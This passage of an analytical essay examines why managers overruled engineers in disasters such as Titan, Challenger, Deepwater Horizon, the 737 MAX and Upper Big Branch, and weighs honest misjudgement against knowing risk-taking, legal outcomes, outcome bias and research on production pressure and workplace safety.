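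Lochridge and Nissen could have helped each other, but they were on bad terms. Lochridge said that Nissen had met his safety concerns with hostility, and a later engineering director recalled that their two teams "hated each other". OceanGate also had fewer engineers left to object, as the engineering team shrank from about 20 people in 2017 to three in 2023. The company had no director of engineering in 2023, so a rule requiring that director's approval would have had no effect.

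### The bang on Dive 80

On 15 July 2022, as Titan, then on its second hull, neared the surface after a visit to the Titanic, the people inside and the crew of a small boat above them heard a loud bang. Rush said it was probably the frame knocking against something, and that deep-sea vehicles make a lot of noise. OceanGate inspected the outside of Titan but did not remove the insert to look at the inside of the hull.

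The company could check Rush's explanation against the strain gauge readings, which jumped at the moment of the bang. On the next three dives, the hull also deformed differently in the first few hundred metres of water. A shift of the hull in its frame could explain the bang, but it is much harder to see how that would change the hull's response to pressure on later dives. The NTSB concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had probably separated and that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately, but the submersible carried people back down to the Titanic four days after the bang.

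Suppose that cancelling the rest of the season and inspecting the hull would have cost $2 million, and that losing five people and the company would have cost $100 million. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if the bang meant an added risk of that loss of more than 2%. Nobody could have calculated the risk, but after an unexplained bang and a lasting change in the strain data, it would have been hard to argue that it was below 2%.

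The contractor OceanGate sent home that summer had been asking about this noise. She told the US Coast Guard that the director of administration said she had a "bad attitude" and lacked an "explorer mindset", which the director denied. OceanGate's last director of engineering wanted to bring Titan back to the company's base in Washington State and look under the insert, but was told the company could not afford the shipping. Titan instead spent more than six months outdoors in Newfoundland, where the temperature fell to 1°F. OceanGate never accepted a quote of about 1,750 Canadian dollars for a protective cover, although a single passenger paid 250,000 US dollars for a dive. The engineering director left in February 2023, partly because this frustrated him.

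The three agencies that investigated disagree about how the hull failed. The NTSB blames the separated layers, together with further damage of unknown origin after Dive 82, which eventually made part of the hull buckle. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada thinks damage probably built up on every dive. The US Coast Guard could not tell whether the carbon fibre or a glued joint failed first. If the damage was gradual, an inspection after Dive 80 might have revealed less than the NTSB's account implies. But all three agencies fault how OceanGate analysed its monitoring data, which was supposed to make up for not knowing how long the hull would last.

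### Safeguards that depended on Rush

In OceanGate's safety manual, Rush stated that no job was too important to do safely. The US Coast Guard compared the company's many written safeguards with what had happened.

| Safeguard | What it was supposed to do | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Mission director | Cancel a dive if conditions were unsafe | Rush resisted an order during a dive in 2021 |
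| Three-strikes rule | Cancel the day's diving after three significant problems | No written record that it ever cancelled a dive |
| Risk index | Score the danger of each dive from 0 to 100 | The last dive scored 35, but nobody knew what score was too high |
| Pre-dive checklist | Cover 105 points before each dive | No check of the hull or its monitoring system |
| Hull monitoring | Make the pilot abort on a yellow warning, according to staff | No written rule, and no dive ever aborted because of a warning |
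| Director of safety | Run the safety programme | Nobody interviewed could say who this was |
| Board of directors | Direct the company's affairs | Rush controlled most of the information it received |

OceanGate cancelled dives because of bad weather and faulty equipment, so its staff did not ignore safety altogether. Rush also expected other people to follow procedures. On 12 June 2023, a mistake with a valve left waves slamming Titan, with five people inside, against its launch platform. Rush was furious with the platform's operator and stressed the importance of checklists. But investigators found no record that anyone inspected the hull before the fatal dive six days later.

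The mission director's authority was weakest when Rush was the pilot. On the July 2021 dive when Rush resisted dropping the weight tray, he reportedly asked everyone on board to agree to stay down for 24 hours, saying the company would otherwise go out of business. The mission director heard this second-hand, but a message from Titan supports part of the story. In it, the co-pilot, who never dived with OceanGate again, asked the ship to tell his wife what was happening and to buy him a plane ticket.

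Under the manual, the pilot took orders from the mission director except on matters of the submersible's safety. This gave Rush an argument for disobeying in an emergency, when the mission director's authority mattered most. On Dive 80, someone else was piloting Titan and surfaced when the mission director ordered it. Two dives are not much evidence, but a mission director had more reason to expect obedience from an ordinary pilot than from Rush, who could fire the mission director.

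Most of the other safeguards had the same weakness. Rush set the warning limits on the hull monitor, helped to choose the risk scores and decided whether to dive. A safety director, if OceanGate had appointed one, would have worked for him. Such safeguards can catch a chief executive's oversights, but they cannot stop a chief executive who has thought about the risk and wants to go ahead. International rules require many shipping companies to designate a safety contact with direct access to top management, but at OceanGate that person would have had to raise any concerns about Rush's decisions with Rush himself.

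The board's failure to act is harder to explain, because its members did not depend on Rush for a living. OceanGate had advertised one of them, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, as an expert on regulation. He told investigators he had repeatedly reminded Rush that he had no such expertise. He remembered meetings where Rush told the board what the company was going to do, and could not recall any member ever objecting. He said Rush "was and always will remain to me a hero". Another member had designed the hardware for the hull monitor, so he could not easily judge it independently. This is mostly one member's recollection, but it suggests that admiration and a lack of information can silence a board as effectively as fear silences employees.

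No outside body could overrule Rush either. Titan was not registered in any country, and no classification society (an organisation that checks ships against technical standards) had certified it. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, Canada's transport department knew that Titan was operating from Newfoundland but not that it was unregistered, and the department never inspected it.

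### Was Rush to blame, or the company around him?

The US Coast Guard directly blamed Rush. It found that the lack of outside oversight and experienced staff let him "completely ignore vital inspections, data analyses, and preventative maintenance". The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which does not assign fault in any of its investigations, concluded that OceanGate's structure and composition, power dynamics, and social and psychological factors hindered its risk management.

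These explanations are compatible. The Coast Guard's better explains particular decisions, such as the refusal of an audible alarm, which witnesses traced to Rush personally, while the Canadian one better explains why nobody corrected him. Power dynamics can explain why employees stayed silent after watching Lochridge and Nissen lose their jobs. They explain less about the board, where social factors such as loyalty and the habit of consensus probably mattered more.

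Rush's psychology is the hardest part to test, because he is dead and investigators had to infer what he believed. Still, his reaction to Dive 80 looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. He accepted a harmless explanation for the bang even though his own instruments gave him reason to doubt it.

The NTSB put more weight on engineering, naming OceanGate's inadequate engineering process as the probable cause and weak regulations and voluntary guidance as contributing factors. On this view, replacing Rush would not have been enough, because his successor would still not have known how strong the hull was. A more cautious chief executive might have grounded Titan after Dive 80, but nobody at OceanGate could have overruled one who chose to keep diving.

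### Why sharing the danger did not make Rush cautious

Rush risked his own life on Titan many times. One might naturally expect someone who shares a danger to judge it carefully, and think that executives would take fewer risks if they had to fly in their own rockets.

But sharing a danger gives people a stronger reason to avoid it only if they believe it is real. Suppose that Rush valued his own life at $100 million. If he thought the chance of disaster was 1 in 100,000, going on the dive himself would have added only $1,000 to its expected cost. If he had thought the chance was 10%, it would have added $10 million. When passengers worried that the slamming on 12 June had damaged the hull, he told them that Titan was basically "indestructible". If he believed that, he had little reason to be afraid of diving in it.

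Rush also stood to lose if Titan did not dive. According to the US Coast Guard, he put $1.85 million into OceanGate in 2022 and 2023, and the company asked employees to go without pay for a while. It had already spent its customers' money, so it could not easily refund them. By mid-June 2023, Titan had not left its launch platform that season. A passenger remembered Rush saying, "I'm going to get a dive in, even if it kills me." He may have only been venting frustration, but he was under much more pressure to dive than a passenger with nothing invested in the company.

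His willingness to dive may also have reassured his customers. The waiver they signed mentioned death nine times and said that Titan was experimental and uncertified, but it also said that Titan had made almost 90 dives. The hull they were about to board had made 35 of those dives, and the hull that had cracked had made most of the others.

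## Whether the decision-makers knew they were taking an unacceptable risk

Rush fired people who told him that Titan was dangerous, and then dived in it himself. The firings suggest that he knew about the danger and wanted nobody to mention it, but the dives suggest that he did not believe Titan was dangerous. The other five cases also raise the question of whether the decision-makers knew they were taking an unacceptable risk, and people who have read the same documents disagree about the answer.

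### Two explanations

One explanation is amoral calculation, in which managers knowingly risked lives or broke the law for gain. The phrase "amoral calculators" comes from a 1984 essay on regulation by the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz. They thought other companies broke the law because they disagreed with a rule in principle or were too badly organised to follow it. They argued that regulators should police the calculators, negotiate with the principled objectors and advise the incompetent companies.

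After Challenger, many people concluded that NASA's managers were amoral calculators. The Presidential Commission had described a tight schedule, managers who rejected engineers' advice, and a warning that never reached top officials.

Vaughan argued instead that the managers made an honest mistake. In her account, they followed the rules and shared beliefs of their workplace, which led them to misread ambiguous evidence.

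### What changed Vaughan's mind

Vaughan began with the first explanation. In 1986 she was writing a book comparing corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, and wanted a case of misconduct by a large organisation not run for profit. NASA looked ideal, and she expected it to fill one chapter.

Vaughan needed broken rules to show misconduct. She recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004) that she picked the three most controversial apparent violations and studied them closely. In the thirteenth month she found that NASA's procedures had allowed all three. "My hypothesis went into the trash can, and I started over," she writes. She then worked through a collection of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, along with transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators.

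Some of the most damning evidence looked different in light of how NASA used certain words. Members of the Commission were angry that Mulloy had waived the launch constraint, apparently because they took "waive" to mean "ignore". At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that followed an extra review. Feynman was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster paperwork, but Vaughan found them in the paperwork for other parts of the shuttle too. NASA had decided before the first flight that engineers must judge whether each remaining risk was acceptable. Boisjoly's 1985 memo warned of a "catastrophe", but that word was also NASA's official label for the effect of certain failures, and more than 700 parts were in the same category as the boosters.

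She also thought hindsight had biased the Commission's choice of witnesses. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference. The Commission called the seven who had opposed the launch and none who had favoured it.

These discoveries show that the managers were not secretly evading NASA's procedures, but Vaughan's claim that they broke no rules goes too far. Marshall's rules required good reason to think that the damage would not recur, and a signed waiver does not prove that Mulloy had such a reason. The February 1985 briefing to headquarters relied on a backup seal that NASA had officially stopped counting as a backup. Boisjoly also wrote in his memo that it was a "jump ball" whether a joint would hold, which was not official language.

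### How honest people could have decided to launch

Vaughan's argument starts with the years before the teleconference, when engineers and managers repeatedly agreed that the damage to the seals was tolerable. They therefore began the call with an official conclusion that the joint was safe enough to fly.

She then asks why they had kept agreeing. NASA had inherited a demand for rigorous, quantitative engineering from the Apollo moon programme. In the 1970s it won support for the shuttle by promising that the vehicle would largely pay for itself, which made cost and schedule part of everyone's job. As NASA relied more on contractors, it also added many more procedures. Vaughan explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that people who satisfied all these demands felt they were doing their work properly. She thinks schedule pressure had already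 affected which options they considered before they made any conscious choice.

In a 1992 interview, the manager of the booster project said that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because without working parachutes the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said, and that had no serious economic consequences. He had focused on the problem that cost more money, without ever weighing money against lives.

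People outside the booster team did not correct the mistake because they depended on that team for information. By the time a risk assessment reached the top review, a thick package of charts and a day of argument had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that the organisation's structure hid the problem without anyone deciding to hide it.

Vaughan finds the same influences on 27 January 1986. Thiokol's engineers rushed to finish before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin, and NASA's managers found errors in the engineers' charts. Some people with useful information kept quiet because they thought others were better placed to speak. Staff at the two NASA sites expected Thiokol to stop the launch, but the engineers in Utah did not know this. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting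 more damage to the seals, but not a catastrophe.

NASA's earlier delays also suggest that it did not simply risk lives to stay on schedule. It had already delayed Challenger's launch three times, and the previous shuttle flight seven times. The booster engineers who opposed the launch had previously caused a two-month delay.

### "You make us sound like puppets"

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed. Only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, complaining, "You make us sound like puppets."

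According to Boisjoly's own account, *Telecon Meeting*, the engineers had stated the danger plainly. One of their charts listed a "high probability of no secondary seal capability" if gas eroded through the primary ring after the first moments of ignition. He writes that Thiokol's managers fully supported the recommendation not to launch until they went off the line. Mason then asked the other managers in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly, and nobody answered. The fax that followed included an "engineering assessment", which Boisjoly calls a lie because the engineers had made no new assessment during the break.

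McDonald said of his refusal to sign, "I just thought we were taking risks we shouldn't be taking," according to an NPR obituary that Slashdot reposted as *Remembering Allan McDonald the Engineer Who Said 'No' To the Challenger Launch*. His 2009 memoir also describes a financial motive. NASA was considering a second supplier for the boosters and had delayed signing a large contract with Thiokol. Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), a review of the memoir, puts the possible loss at more than $1 billion and concludes that managers at both organisations prioritised business over safety.

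The engineers told the managers that the launch was dangerous, but they could not say how dangerous. Boisjoly wrote in his notebook that night that he hoped the launch would not "result in a catastrophe". The next morning he told colleagues that he hoped for a safe flight, after which inspectors would find the seals burned almost through and someone would finally stop the flights. He evidently thought that both a disaster and a narrow escape were possible.

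The contract gave Thiokol's managers a reason to want the joint to be safe. It is much weaker evidence that they believed the joint was unsafe and recommended launching anyway. Destroying a shuttle would endanger the contract far more than a day's delay would, so managers who understood the risk and were thinking only of the contract would probably have waited.

Vaughan points out that even NASA's harshest critics, including Boisjoly, McDonald and Feynman, did not accuse anyone of knowingly risking lives that night to meet the schedule. This is a good defense of NASA's managers but a weaker one for Thiokol's, because the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position to please a major customer.

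### Does explaining the decision excuse it?

The philosopher Robert Allinson (1998) argues in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that Vaughan's account leaves nobody responsible. He quotes her statement that, given the participants' cultures, "it is unlikely that the decision they reached could have been otherwise". If that is true, he says, they were cogs in a machine and made no real choice. He also thinks following the rules is a poor defence when lives are at stake. Nobody had told the astronauts about the O-rings, so they could not decide for themselves whether the risk was acceptable.

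Allinson overstates his case when he says nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against launching. Nobody polled them, and by Vaughan's count some were in favour. But Allinson is right that the launch was not inevitable, since people from the same workplace acted differently that night. McDonald refused to sign, and Kilminster at first refused to recommend a launch that his engineers opposed.

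Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, is mostly persuaded by Vaughan but objects that she often argues nobody did wrong because they followed the rules. This "tends to assume what needs to be proven", since people can use rules as cover. He adds that she seems to have had less evidence from inside Thiokol, where managers reversed the recommendation not to launch.

Vaughan replies that she never meant to excuse anyone. In her 1998 article she writes that punishment is appropriate and that people must answer for the harm they cause. But she argues that whoever replaces them will face the same pressures. She also blames the politicians and senior officials who had promised cheap, routine spaceflight.

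Whether the managers deserve punishment depends on what they should have known as well as what they knew. In law, negligence means failing to take reasonable care, whether or not the person noticed the danger. Recklessness means noticing a serious risk and taking it without good reason. Mason knew that the engineers objected and that nobody could quantify the effect of the cold, but he did not ask them how likely they thought a disaster was. He could be to blame for not asking, even if he expected the crew to return safely.

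### Evidence that separates the two explanations

Nobody can observe what a manager believed, but managers who knowingly took a risk should tend to behave differently from those who honestly misjudged it. People who know that something is dangerous or illegal have a reason to hide it, keep a private record of the truth and punish anyone who talks. Those who think it is safe have less reason to do so and may be willing to take the risk themselves.

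Each test can mislead, because people also hide things they consider harmless but troublesome to explain, and someone who sincerely believes the risk is acceptable may still fire a critic out of irritation. The table lists the cases in rough order, from closest to honest misjudgement to closest to deliberate risk-taking.

| Case | Did people conceal the problem? | Did they keep separate records? | Did they punish objectors? | Did they follow the rules? | Did those deciding share the risk? |
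|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Managers did not pass the objection up | No sign of it | No sign of it before the launch | Mostly, though this is disputed | No |
| Columbia | No, they discussed the foam openly | No sign of it | No, but engineers feared going over managers' heads | Not always | No |
| Deepwater Horizon | Halliburton did not point out failed cement tests | No sign of it | No sign of it | BP departed from its own cementing rules | Only the supervisors on the rig |
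| Titan | OceanGate did not tell customers about the crack when it cancelled their trip | No sign of it | Yes | The company ignored many of its own rules | Rush did |
| 737 MAX | Boeing withheld facts about MCAS and a broken alert | No sign of it | Some employees feared it | An FAA draft review said yes, but Boeing broke an internal requirement | No |
| Upper Big Branch | Yes, with coded warnings of inspections | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |

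Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, notes that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's statement of organisational causes fitted Challenger perfectly, except that Columbia's managers also made decisions through informal channels outside NASA's rules. Some of the Board's staff thought that any manager in Ham's position would have reacted as she did, and one called her "just the person who happened to be standing there at the time". That is too generous, because Ham had written during the flight that the argument for tolerating foam was "lousy". But her criticism of the argument does not show that she believed the wing was broken.

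The two BP supervisors who accepted the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon were on the rig themselves, so it is very unlikely that they thought the well was leaking.

Boeing and OceanGate are harder to classify. Boeing employees hid the importance of MCAS to protect a training target, but many seem to have believed pilots could cope with it. Rush silenced people who warned him about a danger he apparently did not believe in. In both cases, people deliberately suppressed information that could have corrected an honest mistake, so neither knowing risk-taking nor honest error is enough to explain what happened on its own.

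At Upper Big Branch, the coded warnings and the second set of books are hard to explain unless people knew they were breaking the law. The memo about Ross's findings openly weighed coal production against fines, and Blankenship's recorded worry about the memo shows that he had thought about the possibility of a fatal accident. None of this shows that he expected an explosion. Massey's managers could have taken the fines into account and still misjudged the danger.

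The decision-makers may not have felt like criminals. Vaughan uses an American price-fixing case to argue that people can knowingly break the law and still see their behaviour as normal. The executives in that case admitted knowing that their actions were illegal, but they were following the norms of their industry.

### What the courts decided

Criminal trials provide only limited evidence of whether the decision-makers knew the risk was unacceptable. Prosecutors have to prove what a defendant knew or intended, but the required state of mind depends on the crime, and several of these cases involved crimes that did not require anyone to have foreseen a disaster.

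In December 2015 a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour. It acquitted him of the more serious charges of deceiving investors and regulators about the company's safety record. The judge sentenced him to a year in prison, the maximum, and fined him $250,000. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017, ruling that reckless disregard for whether the mine would break the law counted as wilful. His later attempts to overturn the conviction failed. He is the only chief executive convicted in the six cases, and the jury did not have to find that he had caused or foreseen the explosion.

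BP pleaded guilty in January 2013 to 11 counts of manslaughter and to obstructing Congress, and agreed to pay $4 billion. The manslaughter law it broke, which covers deaths aboard ships, requires only negligence, so the plea was not an admission that BP knowingly risked lives. BP admitted that its supervisors had negligently misread the pressure test. The obstruction charge was about how much oil was leaking after the blowout, so it is not evidence of what anyone knew beforehand.

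BP was convicted of manslaughter for a mistake made by the two supervisors, Kaluza and Vidrine. Prosecutors also charged both men with manslaughter. The courts threw out some of those charges because the law on ships did not cover drilling supervisors, and prosecutors dropped the rest in 2015. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same offence in 2016.

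The Department of Justice charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, but agreed to postpone the prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In 2024 the department said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the department decided to drop the case in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case that November, although he disagreed that this served the public interest.

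A jury acquitted Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, of fraud in March 2022. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the more powerful version of MCAS. In a November 2016 message, after coming across that version in a simulator, he said he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The acquittal means only that prosecutors could not convince the jury that he was dishonest. Boeing made its admission to avoid a trial, so no court tested it. Both cases were about hiding how MCAS worked, and neither required proof that anyone expected a crash.

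Nobody faced criminal charges over Challenger or Columbia. Boisjoly tried to sue Thiokol and NASA without success, according to Ethics Alarms' *Ethics Hero Emeritus* (2012). After Columbia, someone on a House committee asked Vaughan whether criminal charges would be appropriate. Another participant became angry when Vaughan said that Congress had contributed to the disaster by giving NASA too little money for its goals. The US Coast Guard thought Rush, who died on Titan, might have faced prosecution if he had survived.

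### Why it matters for preventing disasters

A penalty deters people only if they think they might incur it. Suppose that waiting would cost a company $1 million and that a disaster would bring a $1 billion fine. A manager who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 will expect the fine to add $10 million to the average cost of going ahead, and will wait. A manager who believes NASA's official figure of 1 in 100,000 will expect it to add $10,000, and would wait only if the fine exceeded $100 billion.

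Penalties for breaking rules, whether or not a disaster follows, should work better against a company like Massey, which knew it was violating the law. If its average fine had been $150,000 instead of about $1,500, each one would have cost as much as six hours of the longwall's full output. But larger fines may achieve less than this suggests. Scholz (1997) reported that safety improved at American workplaces after inspectors imposed a penalty, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. Perhaps a fine of any size draws managers' attention to a problem they had neglected. Pay can also weaken penalties. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) argue that when misconduct is profitable, managers' contracts often undermine attempts to deter both them and the company. For example, a company could offer bonuses large enough to make the personal risk worth taking.

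It is uncertain how often decision-makers deliberately weigh the costs and benefits of taking such risks. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, which found evidence in only two that people had carefully done so. Private companies may behave differently, and people who make these calculations may avoid writing them down.

Even if most disasters begin with honest mistakes, punishment can have other purposes. Granik (2026) argues that the law should treat corporate crime within the same framework as other crime, with more attention to blame and victims. The law already punishes drunk drivers who kill people, though they rarely mean to, and it could apply a similar standard to managers who recklessly ignore warnings.

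An organisation can catch honest mistakes before anyone dies only if it hears from people who do not share its assumptions. Vaughan recommends regulators who visit often, know the work and use penalties mainly as a threat. She also wants regulators to make senior executives match their goals to the resources available, since a fine alone can increase the financial pressure that contributed to the problem.

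Her approach would probably have been better suited to NASA than to Massey, where guards warned the miners whenever an inspector arrived. Treating every mistake as a crime also gives people good reason to say nothing, for fear of prosecution.

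## What disasters can and cannot show about overruling engineers

People study these six cases because they ended in deaths, so the cases are a poor guide to how dangerous it usually is to overrule an engineer. Measuring that danger would require counting all the overrides, including those after which nothing went wrong, and all the objections that managers heeded, including the needless ones.

### What the missing cases could hide

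Suppose that engineers across an industry raise 1,000 serious objections, and that in 30 of these cases going ahead would cause a disaster. Managers override 900 of the objections and heed 100. These invented figures show one way it could turn out:

| | Going ahead would cause a disaster | Going ahead would be safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers override the objection | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Managers heed the objection | 21 | 79 | 100 |

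These managers are good at recognising real danger. They heeded only 100 of the 1,000 objections but prevented 21 of the 30 disasters, whereas heeding 100 at random would have prevented about three. But investigators would study only the nine disasters that happened. They would find an overruled engineer behind every one, just as they would have behind all 27 if the managers had chosen at random, and might conclude that managers never listen.

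The 891 safe overrides do not prove that the managers were right either, even though they made up 99% of all overrides. If waiting costs $1 million and a disaster costs $1 billion, as in the earlier example, heeding the 900 overruled objections would have cost $900 million and prevented nine disasters costing $9 billion.

The bottom row of the table is hard to fill in for real organisations. If NASA waits for a warm day and the shuttle returns safely, nobody learns what would have happened in the cold. Nissen's refusal to approve Titan's first hull is a rare exception, because a pilot soon found a crack in it.

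### How knowing the ending changes people's judgment

Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result even when you know everything that the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to go ahead with an operation on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

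The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they did not. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart surgery case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death. Most thought the outcome should count, but even among the 44 who thought it should not, ratings were higher after a success.

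Hindsight bias is the related tendency to overestimate how likely an event looked beforehand once you know it happened. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested this on 76 Stanford students with a negligence case. American courts often treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability, the same comparison that sets the threshold for delaying a launch. In the experiment, a city could pay $100,000 a year for a bridge operator who would prevent floods costing $1 million each, so hiring one made sense only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

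Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood, and 6 out of 25 would have hired the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 29 out of 51 found the city negligent for not hiring one. In about half of the trials, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to imagine how things could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of the students who heard it found the city negligent, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

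The students decided alone, unlike a jury, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. The evidence for hindsight bias is also less consistent than it once seemed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 study; one succeeded and two failed. Outcome bias looks like the safer explanation for harsh verdicts after a disaster.

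Taking the outcome into account is not always a bias. Baron and Hershey accept that the outcome can be evidence of what a decision-maker knew, if we have no better evidence. *Finding Error*, an article on hindsight in legal decisions, argues that this inference is rational when a defendant was in a position to know about the danger and has a reason to hide it. That fits Massey, whose managers kept hazards out of the official books. It applies less to Thiokol's managers, because we already know most of what they knew from the Commission's hearings and documents.

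### The ice on Challenger's launch pad

On the morning of the Challenger launch, NASA also went ahead despite a warning that turned out not to matter. Workers had left water running overnight to keep the pipes on the launch pad from freezing, and it covered much of the tower in ice. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice would strike the heat-shield tiles when the engines lit.

Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, could see some of the ice on television in California. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had asked his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought launching was not safe. At a 9 a.m. meeting, one of them told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered a milder warning that the ice added a small risk nobody could quantify. NASA's engineers in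 Florida and Houston had calculated that the falling ice would not reach the orbiter, and Aldrich decided to continue.

The Commission concluded that ice did not cause the accident. It still called the decision to launch questionable, but found Rockwell's advice too ambiguous to say that NASA had overridden a recommendation not to launch. Rockwell's vice president of engineering had thought serious damage was unlikely, though he could not rule it out. If ice had destroyed Challenger, people would probably quote Rockwell's advice as a clear warning that NASA ignored.

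### Flying Discovery over two "no-go" votes

NASA's administrator overrode his experts much more openly in 2006. The shuttle Discovery was about to fly STS-121 with foam covering 37 metal fittings on its fuel tank. NASA's engineers rated the danger from this foam "probable/catastrophic", which meant that it would probably cause catastrophic damage over about 100 flights. According to Harwood's *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (2006), no shuttle had ever flown with a system formally rated as an unacceptable risk. NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, both voted against the launch. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported further opposition at three of the agency's centres.

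NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, argued that the agency might lose a shuttle to the foam, but not its crew, because the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. The government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and he thought NASA had to accept some risk to finish the station by then. It was also unclear whether a redesign would be safer. Spaceflight Now reported that a redesigned fitting cover had lost a large chunk of foam in a wind tunnel, while the old design had shed only a little.

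O'Connor and Scolese wrote by hand on the flight certificate that they were "no-go" but did not object to proceeding, because the crew had a way to survive. An appeal would have gone to Griffin, who had already heard their arguments in person and formally accepted the risk. O'Connor had voted no partly to make sure Griffin made the decision himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. On Challenger, nobody took the engineers' objection to NASA's top officials.

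Griffin's argument had a weakness, because a rescue shuttle would have had the same foam on its tank. O'Connor admitted that launching one would have been a difficult decision.

Discovery returned safely that July, but this is very weak evidence about who was right. If "probable" meant an even chance of catastrophic damage over 100 flights, the risk on each flight was about 0.7%, so Discovery was very likely to avoid such damage even if the engineers' rating was correct.

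### The heat shield on Artemis II

NASA had a similar dispute before Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. On the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022, charred material broke off the Orion capsule's heat shield in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that the material was not porous enough to let out hot gas that built up during re-entry, as jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257* explains. NASA kept a nearly identical shield for Artemis II and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to control the heating.

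Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and an expert on heat shields, told AccuWeather in January that he had spent months trying to get NASA's leaders to listen to his warnings. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he writes that NASA would not let him present his case at a meeting at its headquarters on 8 January, which the new administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened by declaring the decision final. This is only Camarda's account, and NASA had also appointed an independent team to review the damage. One of its members, Danny Olivas, also a former astronaut, supported the flight, although he told KEYT, "This is a deviant heat shield."

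The crew landed safely on 10 April. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, said the shield had lost material in about nine places, according to a news report reposted in *Raumfahrt*. NASA (2026) found that the shield's performance matched the ground tests.

This is much better evidence for NASA's view than a safe landing alone. Before the flight, Orion's programme manager said in National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* that he expected the shield to lose some material, but much less than on Artemis I. Heavier loss would have proved him wrong even if the crew had survived. The result does not justify the way Camarda says NASA treated him, because that treatment would have prevented him from presenting even a decisive argument at that meeting.

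Disasters usually reveal more about how an organisation makes decisions than safe outcomes do. Suppose good decision-making leads to a disaster once in 1,000 launches and bad decision-making once in 100, and we initially think the two are equally likely. A disaster raises the chance that the decision-making was bad from 50% to 91%. A safe flight lowers it only to 49.8%. Studying disasters is therefore a reasonable way to find bad decision-making, but not to measure how often overrides do harm.

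### Injuries at companies that just meet their profit forecasts

Researchers can choose companies by the pressure they are under, rather than by whether they had a disaster, and then count the injuries. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used stock-market analysts' profit forecasts to identify companies under pressure. eBay's shares fell 22% when it missed a forecast by a penny, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Because even a small miss can lower the share price this much, companies that exactly meet or barely beat their forecasts are more likely than others to have strained to do so.

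Caskey and Ozel matched the forecasts to injury records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Their sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to their summary, reposted by Metroforensics (2017). Injury and illness rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast, after controlling for other factors. In the raw figures, about one worker in 24 was injured at these companies, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. The difference is roughly five extra injuries a year for every 1,000 workers. The companies with more injuries also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which suggests how the pressure might have caused harm.

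The study shows a correlation, and companies that just meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways Caskey and Ozel could not measure. It also left out financial companies and regulated industries. Employers supply the injury records, and those under pressure may underreport injuries, as Massey did, so the true difference could be larger. The biggest limitation is that most workplace injuries have little in common with the loss of a shuttle, and the records do not show whether anyone objected beforehand. The study supports the claim that production pressure makes work somewhat more dangerous, but it cannot show that pressure causes managers to overrule engineers.

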